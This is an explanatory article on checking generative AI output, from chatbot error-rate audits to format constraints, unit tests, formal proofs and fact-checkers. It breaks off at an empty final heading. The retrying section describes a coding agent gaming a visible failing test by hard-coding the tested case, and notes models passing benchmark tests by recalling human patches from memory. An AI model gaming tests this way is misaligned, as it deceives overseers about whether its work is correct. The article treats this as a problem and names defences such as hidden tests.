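# Checking generative AI output in practice: automated checks, human review and the cost of unverified answers

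## What it means to check an AI answer

Generative AI systems are programs that respond to a request with an output, such as text, images, code or a proposed action. The ones most people use, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Outputs are often right but sometimes wrong. Verification means finding out whether a particular output is correct before relying on it. In an automated check, a program does this without anyone present, for example by looking up a cited article to confirm that it exists. In human review, a person does it who has the power to correct or reject the output.

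This is now an everyday problem. About half of American adults use chatbots and 42% use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search engine results.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the finished sentence is true. The probable sentence is also the true one when the training text repeats a fact thousands of times in similar words, but it can be false if the fact is rare, local or recently changed. For example, if a shop has an unusual returns policy, the most probable sentence about its returns describes the policy of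 most other shops, and it reads as fluently as a correct one.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) defines hallucination, the usual term for a false AI answer, as output that is factually incorrect yet appears plausible. Summarising earlier research, the paper lists several causes: flawed or biased training data, a mismatch between what training rewards and what users expect, and limits in how models select words. It also cites theoretical work showing that no model can be factually correct on every possible input.

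Many assistants now search the web before answering. That helps with recent facts, but an assistant can still retrieve an old page or misread a current one. Assistants also rarely decline questions they are likely to get wrong. In the tests for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions about the news.

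### Three ways for an answer to fail

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a shop's website about returning a jacket, and it replies, "Refunds take 14 days, cover sale items, need a receipt and are free." The reply contains four claims, all in the same tone. Under the shop's written policy, refunds arrive within 14 days and require a receipt, but sale items can only be exchanged, and the policy doesn't cover fees. So two of the claims are right, one is false, and one is neither supported nor contradicted.

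A false claim is the easiest failure to identify, since one line of the policy refutes "cover sale items". An omission is harder to see. If the shop also refuses to take back worn clothes and the answer leaves that out, all four claims could be true and the customer could still make a wasted trip. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes real cases of this kind, in which several chatbots gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader can notice a missing caveat only if they know, or at least suspect, that there is one.

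An answer can also be correct and complete but answer the wrong question. If the customer had asked how long they have to return the jacket, "Refunds take 14 days" would correctly state when the money arrives, but a customer who mistook that for the return deadline could miss the actual deadline. Someone who checked the answer only against the policy would find no error. They would have to compare it with the question to see the problem.

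### How often public assistants are wrong

Published error rates range from under 10% to 90%, and much of the spread comes from what the testers counted. The newest large audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), collected 2,400 responses to questions about voting in ten American states. It tested the free default models of six developers in June 2026, with web search switched on. For the ordinary voter questions, the researchers first wrote full reference answers from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model then looked for possible problems in each response, and seven analysts made the decisions by hand.

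In English, 71% of the answers to these questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated, and 6% contradicted the reference or included an invented detail, such as a requirement or deadline. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave a date for Election Day that was one day late. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and the worst, Muse Spark, 61%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%.

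De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, counting only those that were outdated or inaccurate. That looks low by their own definitions, because incomplete answers could mislead a voter too. They classed an answer as incomplete when its core was right but a voter following it could still have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline. However, they chose the states partly for recent changes in the law and pending lawsuits, so the rates reflect difficult cases rather than the country as a whole. They also ran each prompt only once.

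Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on an October 2026 study of seven chatbots, in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. But the researchers judged that only 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into turning up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

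The EBU study's headline figure is much more alarming, with at least one significant issue in 45% of 2,709 answers about the news. Journalists at the broadcasters rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact, and a serious fault in any one of these put an answer in the 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, including some that gave no source at all. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%, which is the figure to compare with the election audits. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants were already improving. When the BBC repeated its own test, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The broadcasters seem to have no newer edition, and the EBU was still quoting the 45% in July 2026, as Advanced Television reported in *EBU calls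 for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Broad definitions can raise the number further. The company Forum AI found that four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of those answers contained at least one factual error. Long answers are more likely to fail an "at least one" rule, because every extra sentence could contain an error.

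Short factual questions give lower error rates. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times, using a standard set of such questions. It found Google's AI summaries correct 85% of the time in one round and 91% in a second, after the model changed. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports these results and Google's objection that the study has "serious holes".

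Some audits are designed to trick chatbots, so their error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims from the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were worded as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and an answer counted as a failure if it was muddled at first and only later reached the truth.

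In 2026, free assistants answer roughly one in ten plain factual questions wrong. Where rules vary from place to place, a somewhat larger share of answers leaves out something important. These audits are not well suited to measuring how often assistants give correct answers to the wrong question, because the testers wrote the questions themselves and knew what they meant.

### A rate for the model, a verdict on the answer

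All of these figures come from evaluations, which measure a rate across many answers. Developers produce similar figures before releasing a model by running it on a large set of questions with known answers and counting how many it answers correctly. Verification checks whether a single output in use is correct, which the overall rate can't establish. A customer who knows that nine in ten answers are right still doesn't know whether the one they received is right.

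The evaluator also starts with an answer key, while the customer is asking because they don't have one. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, so a correct answer one day is weak evidence that the next day's will be correct. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots daily for ten weeks and found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

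Evaluation does tell a shop how many wrong answers to expect, and that bears on how well any given check will work.

### Two ways for a check to fail

Checks make mistakes too, in two directions.

| | Check accepts the output | Check blocks or flags the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Correct accept | False reject |
| Output is wrong | False accept | Correct reject |

A false accept is a wrong output that a check lets through, so the customer reads that refunds cover sale items when they don't. A false reject is a correct output that a check blocks or flags, so the customer waits for an employee to confirm it. When the check is a person's own judgement, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) calls accepting incorrect AI answers overreliance and rejecting correct ones underreliance.

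What finally matters to the customer is the residual error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after every check has run. Take 1,000 answers of which 120 are wrong, about the rate in the election audit, and a check that catches 80% of the wrong answers while flagging 5% of the right ones. It stops 96 wrong answers and lets 24 through. It also holds up 44 correct answers and passes 836. If the shop throws away everything flagged, customers see 860 answers, 24 of them wrong, for a residual error rate of 2.8%. In general, with p for the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with, m for the share of wrong outputs the check misses and f for the share of right outputs it flags:

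residual error rate = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If employees instead correct all 140 flagged answers, the rate is 24 in 1,000, or 2.4%.

If the assistant improves until only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong and the check stays the same, the check catches 8 wrong answers and flags about 50 right ones. The check works as well as before, but because there are fewer wrong answers to find, an employee reviewing the flagged answers now sees about six right ones for every wrong one. Before the improvement, more than two-thirds of the flagged answers were wrong.

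A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of wrong answers, about 5 of the original 120 wrong answers get past both when the misses are independent, compared with 24 when both checks miss the same ones.

### What a check costs

Some outputs take far less work to check than to produce. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a person or a very short program can check a finished grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the starting digits are unchanged. The check is the same no matter who filled in the grid, or how. The same is true of a proof in a formal language, which is strict enough for a computer to test every step. Mathematicians may look for a proof for decades, and a program can then check it mechanically, although somebody still has to read the theorem and confirm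 that it is the one they wanted.

A market analysis, by contrast, can take almost as long to check as to write. Suppose a consultant asks an assistant whether a bicycle maker should start selling in Poland and gets a twelve-page report. To check it, the consultant has to find a source for each figure, weigh the evidence a human author would have weighed in making the forecast, and survey the market to find out what is missing. By then they have done most of the analysis. If the report would have taken ten hours to write and takes eight to check, the assistant saves at most two of those ten hours, compared with nearly the whole hour for the Sudoku.

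The refund answer falls in between, with four claims to check against one page of policy. Even there, the effort depends on the type of failure. A single line of the policy settles the claim about sale items, but checking for omissions means reading the whole page. De la Fuente and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale. They had to write down everything a voter would need to know for 150 combinations of state and question before they could call any answer incomplete.

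### Where a check can sit

The shop can check an answer during generation or before display. During generation, its system can fetch the current policy for the model to use when writing, or have the model compare a draft with the policy and revise the draft. Before display, a program can hold the finished answer, test each claim against the policy and block the one about sale items, or it can pass the answer to an employee. Escalation means sending an output to a person because a check flagged it or because the stakes are high.

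When checking is left to the reader, the customer can open the policy page or ring the shop. Few people could do this for everything they read. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, and consider it unrealistic to expect users to verify every response. Checking is also harder for the customer than for the shop, because the customer must first find a policy that the shop already has on file, and each new customer has to repeat the work. However, the customer knows best what they meant to ask.

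After an answer has been used, the shop can still check it by reading a sample of old conversations, or it may learn of the error when a customer brings in a sale jacket and a printout of the conversation. By then the check can protect only later customers. NPR provided a check of this kind when it sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed. Those searches no longer generate a summary.

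## Checks with fixed rules: formats, tests and proofs

Some checks use a program to apply rules that people wrote in advance, so they give the same verdict on the same output every time. The rules may require only that an answer is a whole number, or they may require a complete logical proof. Stricter rules catch more errors, but they take more work to write and suit fewer kinds of output.

### Forcing the format

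Suppose another program has to read the shop assistant's answers about refunds. It needs a form with two fields, one for the number of days and one for whether sale items qualify. The shop describes this form in a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may take. In constrained decoding, software uses the schema at each step to work out which tokens could come next in a valid form. It masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero, so the model picks only from the valid ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this feature, though each supports only part of the standard schema language, according to *ExtractBench* (2026).

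If the model gives a token s the probability P(s), the probability after masking is

P(s) / Z if the schema allows s, and 0 if it doesn't,

where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. Say the model is about to fill in the number of days and gives "14" a probability of 50%, "fourteen" 30% and "30" 20%. The schema allows only digits, so Z is 0.7. The right answer, "14", rises to 71%, but the wrong answer "30" also rises, to 29%. The mask has removed the malformed answer and can't tell the other two apart.

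Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking never makes the right answer less likely, provided that the answer fits the schema and that the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability. The proof doesn't apply if the shop's schema offers only "refund" and "no refund" for sale items, because the right answer, that they can be exchanged, is not in the schema.

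Earlier studies had found that constrained models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and traced most of that loss to differences in prompts and formats between the constrained and unconstrained conditions. However, *ExtractBench* found that accuracy can fall when models fill in large, deeply nested schemas. Very small models may also need room to reason, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid schema can force that reasoning into fields meant for something else. A common remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer.

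Format checks accept any wrong answer that has the right form. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 79% and 100% of their outputs fitted the schema, and with constraints all of them did. The constraints completely fixed one kind of error, prices written as text instead of numbers. But one model that had to search the web and then send an email requested only the search every time, which the schema accepted because it required just one action. Another model requested both actions, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

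The gain in correctness also depends on how often the format was wrong to begin with. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this on tool calls, which are a model's requests to run a function with specific inputs. Two models that already wrote every call in a valid format did not become more accurate. A third model's share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but its share of correct calls rose by only 5.5 points.

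### Checking the values

A validation rule tests the values in a finished output. It might require that a refund date falls after the purchase date, or that a discount lies between 0% and 100%. A program checks the output against the rules and lists any that it breaks.

Recomputation is a stricter version in which the program redoes the arithmetic. If an assistant reads a receipt as 4.98, 12.00 and 3.50 with a total of 20.48, the program adds up the three prices and gets the same total. If the assistant had misread 4.98 as 4.89, the sum would be 20.39 and the check would fail. But the check would still pass if the assistant attached two of the prices to the wrong items, or invented a receipt whose numbers added up.

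The check is much stronger when the program has its own data. If the shop's records show that the customer paid €80 for the jacket, a program can calculate the refund from the record and compare it with the amount in the answer. The main remaining risks are that the record is wrong or belongs to a different order.

### Running code against tests

Programmers had automated checks for code long before AI wrote any. Two of these, type checking and static analysis, examine code without running it. For example, a function might take an item's price and whether it was on sale, and return the refund. A type checker confirms that every operation gets the kind of data it needs, such as a number for the price. Static analysis looks for known bad patterns, such as a variable that never receives a value. Neither can determine whether sale items qualify for a refund.

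A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a shop gives refunds on full-price jackets but not on sale jackets. If the only test checks that a full-price €80 jacket gives a refund of €80, a function that always returns the price will pass, and the shop will refund sale jackets too. A second test with a sale jacket would catch this error, but errors in cases nobody thought to test can still go unnoticed.

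AI coding agents, which edit and run code on their own, often write tests as well. A test that passes whatever the code does is useless, so Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, require each agent's tests to fail on the original, faulty code.

### How wrong code passes

Most of the evidence on how well tests work comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real problem and the code as it stood before a human fixed it. The model writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests. The patch must make certain failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. The tests come from the human's pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it.

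In one task, a patch had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converted the password to text first. The test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI patches without the conversion passed. They would fail on a password stored as a number.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps across the whole benchmark. They generated tests for lines of code that the original tests never ran. They also had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then generated tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

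Stronger tests can reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks that demanded details of the human patch. They revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation. Stronger tests can also miss wrong patches. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which studied a different set of tasks, added tests rejected 264 of 484 patches that were known to be wrong but had passed the original tests. For many tasks, every AI patch that had passed was wrong, so the researchers had no independent correct patch to confirm that a new test was fair.

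METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had actually been merged.

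Not all the rejected patches were wrong, however. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written. Only the first two count as errors in this report. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as human programmers would. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether patches are good enough to merge. Cognition, which develops a coding agent, had open-source maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task writing down what they would require of a patch. A patch that fails any blocking requirement scores zero. Some requirements go beyond the instructions. For example, an agent told about a bug in one place should also fix the same bug elsewhere. The best model at the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

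By then the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. FrontierCode's tasks are also larger, so stricter grading explains only part of that gap. Some of its requirements concern how well code will hold up to later changes more than what it does. In an example from *Introducing FrontierCode*, two ways of printing a warning produce identical text, but the maintainer would reject one because a later change could break it.

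### How right code fails

Tests also reject correct code, and this did more to end OpenAI's use of SWE-bench Verified. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description never requested. For example, one human patch had fixed three problems and its tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

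The 59.4% applies to tasks that a model had trouble with, and flawed tests are one cause of such trouble. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of all 500, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a separate audit that found a mismatch between description and pull request in 13.6% of tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% faulty tasks on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

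METR found much less of this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one task. The two results are compatible because a task can have an unfair test even if the patches that failed it were themselves wrong. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

A score of 97% is odd for a benchmark with this many unfair tests. A model that fails at most 15 of the 500 tasks must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible. Either the engineers were too pessimistic or models have another source for the details that the tasks leave out. OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation. Models from three developers could reproduce some of the human patches from memory, because the projects are public and end up in training data. A patch can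 therefore pass because the model learned the details the test requires during training.

OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers blamed tests that were too weak in 9.4% of all tasks, and an AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The company Datacurve, in an audit that VentureBeat covered in May 2026, reported that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. A language model decided which patches were right, so Datacurve's figures depend on its judgement.

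These tests all began with human programmers, but in daily use an agent often writes the tests for its own patch. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agent-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% of the wrong patches but accepted only 66.8% of the right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were stricter, rejecting 88.6% of wrong patches and accepting 50.2% of right ones. No agent managed, for more than 9.2% of tasks, to write tests that both reproduced the original problem and judged every patch for the task correctly. A patch counts as "right" here if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so some disagreements may come from errors in those tests, although the researchers had screened out tasks with obviously bad ones. They had also removed the easiest tasks.

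### Translating a policy into logic

Most of what an assistant tells customers is neither a number nor code. If an answer has to follow a written policy, a company can translate the policy and the answer into formal logic and have a program compare them. Amazon sells a service that does this, described in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. The company uploads its policy, and the service extracts variables and rules for the company to review and test. A language model then translates each question and answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, compares the result with the rules.

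For the shop, the variables might be "on sale", "refundable" and "has receipt". One rule is that nothing on sale is refundable, and another is that everything refundable has a receipt. The solver can test a claim in two ways:

- If the claim and the rules can't all be true together, the claim contradicts the policy.
- If the rules and the opposite of the claim can't all be true together, the claim follows from the policy.

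"Your sale jacket is refundable" fails the first test, so the answer is wrong. "Your full-price jacket is refundable" is neither contradicted nor proved, because it depends on whether the customer has a receipt. The service can report such unstated assumptions, so it catches some omissions that readers easily miss.

Amazon's service cannot judge a claim if the policy has no variable for it. It cannot check "Refunds are free", for example, because the shop's rules don't cover fees. Amazon gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The service might mark the claim as valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

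Translation is the other weak point. A language model translates both the policy and each answer into logic, and the solver reasons correctly about whatever it receives. Suppose the policy promises refunds "within 14 days". One translation could count from the day the customer sends the jacket back and another from the day the shop receives it. Both are valid logic, but they give different verdicts on a refund that arrives more than 14 days after the customer sent the jacket and less than 14 days after the shop received it.

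Language models can translate sentences into formal logic. According to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), programs easily catch a formula that breaks the rules of the logical language, but checking whether the formula means the same as the original sentence remains an open problem. One approach is to turn the formula back into a sentence, translate that sentence into logic again, and have a solver test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Another is to translate the original sentence several times and look for differences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses repeated translation to find ambiguities in 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

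AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but that figure doesn't show how many wrong answers would get through. The service only reports its findings, so the shop's own software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more detail.

### Machine-checked proofs

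Lean is a programming language for writing formal theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step of a proof follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, then either accepts the proof or returns an error. *Position* (2026) contrasts the kernel with AI models that judge proofs and sometimes accept wrong ones.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the intended one. Suppose the shop wants proof that its refund function is safe and states that the refund never exceeds the price. A function that always refunds nothing satisfies this statement. If a statement's conditions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. Ordinary symbols can also have unexpected meanings. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that type has no negative values.

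A faulty translation can also hide an error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean to check them. Of 137 proofs in its user studies, 57 contained at least one wrong step and another 24 were incomplete. If the translation fixes a wrong step, Lean correctly accepts a proof that the student didn't write. Experts therefore graded both whether the system's verdict was right and whether the Lean version was faithful to the student's text.

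*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies proof to the actions of AI agents. Before an agent's tool call goes through, a procedure proved correct in Lean checks it against a formal policy, trusted data and the agent's earlier actions. A shop could use this check to stop an agent from refunding the same order twice. The guarantee holds only if the formal policy matches what the shop intended and the data are right.

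### Retrying until a check passes

When an output fails an automated check, the usual response is to have the model try again. Let p now be the probability that an attempt is right, a the check's false-accept rate and r its false-reject rate. (In the formula for the residual error rate, these two rates were m and f, and p was the share of wrong outputs.) An attempt is right and passes with probability p(1 − r), and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)a. So the probability that an accepted output is right is

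p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so if attempts are independent and all three rates stay the same, an output accepted on the fifth attempt is as reliable as one accepted on the first. Retrying only makes it more likely that the user gets an answer.

The difficulty of the request matters a lot. The middle column below uses a check that lets through 10% of wrong outputs and blocks 5% of right ones. The last column uses the rates for Claude Opus 5's tests in the patch study, a = 14.1% and r = 33.2%.

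| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted outputs that are right, with a = 10% and r = 5% | Accepted outputs that are right, with agent-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 70.4% | 54.2% |

The first check reduces the error rate on easy requests from 20% to 2.6%, about an eighth of the original rate. On hard requests, it reduces the rate from 80% to 29.6%, still more than a third of the original. The check thus removes a smaller proportion of errors on the requests where the model makes the most, and users cannot tell from a "passed" result whether their request was easy or hard.

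The weakest check is a schema that accepts every well-formed answer, right or wrong. In the formula, a is then 1 and r is 0, so accepted answers are right with probability p, as if there were no check. The strongest is a proof checker working on a correctly stated theorem. Here a is 0, so every accepted proof is right, however small p is. A developer can therefore run thousands of attempts and lose only computing time.

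With an imperfect check, unlimited retries can raise the overall error rate. Suppose the first check from the table is applied to 1,000 requests, half of them easy (p = 80%) and half hard (p = 20%). After one attempt each, 525 outputs pass, and 50 of those (9.5%) are wrong. If the system retries until every request has an accepted output, 161 of the 1,000 (16.1%) are wrong. The extra answers come mostly from hard requests, where an accepted output is more likely to be wrong. Sending a request to a person after two or three failed attempts avoids much of this increase.

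Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A model that misunderstands a request will often repeat its mistake, in which case the check either rejects every attempt or passes the first one. Attempts are also linked when the model sees why the last one failed. This can help it fix a real error, which raises p. But a coding agent that sees the failing test can write code that handles only the tested case, for example by returning €0 for the one sale jacket in the test and the full price for every other. Then a rises with each attempt, and a late pass is less reliable than an early one. Hiding some tests from the agent until the end makes this shortcut harder.

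## Checking an answer against its sources

Few organisations have a formal version of their rules, but a program can also compare an answer with ordinary text, such as the shop's returns policy, an encyclopaedia or a web page that the answer cites. It checks for source support, meaning that the text states or implies what the answer claims.

An answer needs checking against its sources even when the model was given the right text before writing. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI summarised documents they were given. Their hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

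### From an answer to a verdict

Most checkers of this kind follow the same five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with a name.
3. Retrieve evidence, either from a fixed document or by searching the web.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. A language model usually does this.
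5. Combine the verdicts into one result for the whole answer.

The shop assistant's reply was "Refunds take 14 days, cover sale items, need a receipt and are free." The first four steps turn it into this:

| Claim | Evidence in the policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds take 14 days | Refunds arrive within 14 days | Supported |
| Refunds cover sale items | Customers can only exchange sale items | Contradicted |
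| Refunds need a receipt | Customers must show a receipt | Supported |
| Refunds are free | None | Not addressed |

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. If the shop added a line to its policy stating that refunds are free, precision would rise to 75%, but the answer would still be useless to a customer with a sale jacket, who would act on the one wrong claim.

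Precision misses this because it gives every claim the same weight. A shop that wants to stop bad answers needs a stricter rule, such as holding back any answer with a contradicted claim. It also has to decide how to handle claims that the policy doesn't address. Many benchmarks count both these and contradicted claims as unsupported, although some claims that the policy doesn't address are true.

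A strict rule that every claim must be right is hard to satisfy in long answers. If an answer has n independent claims and each is right with probability q, the whole answer is right with probability qⁿ. When q is 98%, an answer with four claims is entirely right 92% of the time, one with 20 claims 67% of the time, and one with 100 claims 13% of the time. Average precision is 98% in all three cases. In practice errors cluster. For example, an assistant that has retrieved last year's policy may get several claims wrong at once. Somewhat more long answers are therefore free of errors than the formula predicts for the same average precision.

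### The first automatic versions

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) compared three systems by factual precision, the share of facts in an answer that a source supports. They asked each system for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check the results against Wikipedia. The freelancers checked single facts rather than whole sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. An average biography contained between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, the only one that searched the web. Precision was lower for facts that came later in a biography, so the additional claims in longer answers were less reliable.

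Checking a biography by hand cost $4. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge each fact. The best variant for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score. That accuracy applies only to the total, where wrongly accepted facts cancel out wrongly rejected ones. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were wrongly accepted facts, so its totals were often less accurate. A method can therefore measure a model's error rate well and still be unreliable for checking a single claim.

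SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches Google instead of a fixed source. It runs repeated searches for each fact and judges support from the short snippets in the results (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *DeepFact*). In a comparison in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), SAFE found an average of 94 claims in answers of about 465 words. It ran 94 searches and used about 59,000 tokens per answer.

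### How accurate the checkers are now

The fourth step is the easiest to test on its own, by giving a checker both the claim and the document. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark does this with 29,320 human-labelled claims. Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore, which their company sells, reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best published system in November 2026. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones.

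Those rates are less useful than they sound. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the checker catches 77 of them and misses 23, but it also flags 163 supported claims, about two false rejects for every unsupported claim it catches. If false rejects are independent, an answer with 20 supported claims has only a 2% chance of passing without a flag.

A single wrong detail in a long text is especially hard to catch. In summaries of full-length news articles, GauntletScore found 33 of 57 unsupported claims, and one of the three models it combines found only 21 on its own.

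Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes in the human labels. On ExpertQA, one of the benchmark's eleven datasets, the leading systems all score about 60%. Huang and colleagues had experts re-examine ExpertQA cases in which the group's checker disagreed with the label. The experts often agreed with the checker. On another dataset, correcting for such cases raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 82% to 93%.

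Huang and colleagues also tested checkers that must find their own evidence, using 621 claims from 15 long research reports written by AI systems. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, runs several searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries omit. If the evidence is still not enough, it searches again. All the checkers below ran on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Cost per 100 claims |
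|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | $0.18 | $18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 | $21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $116 |

With the newer GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because experts settled the benchmark's final labels partly by reviewing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. Still, its lead over SAFE is large. About six in ten of the claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have beaten SAFE, which accepted just 41% of the supported claims. The evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole document, and a checker that reads only snippets tends to reject what it can't confirm.

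People find these reports hard to check too. Without an AI checker, PhD-level specialists in the subject correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims, most of which contained planted errors.

The most accurate method costs more than $100 for a long report, so it makes sense only if an error would be expensive. Cheaper checkers for ordinary answers are less accurate. ElementCheck needs about 21 searches and 25,000 tokens per answer when it runs on the small model GPT-4o mini. Its average balanced accuracy was between 65% and 70%, depending on the model it used, excluding sentences it failed to check. On a shared set of sentences, it was no better than an older checker, VeriScore, at separating supported claims from the rest, but it was better at telling contradicted claims from those without enough evidence.

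### Does the cited page exist?

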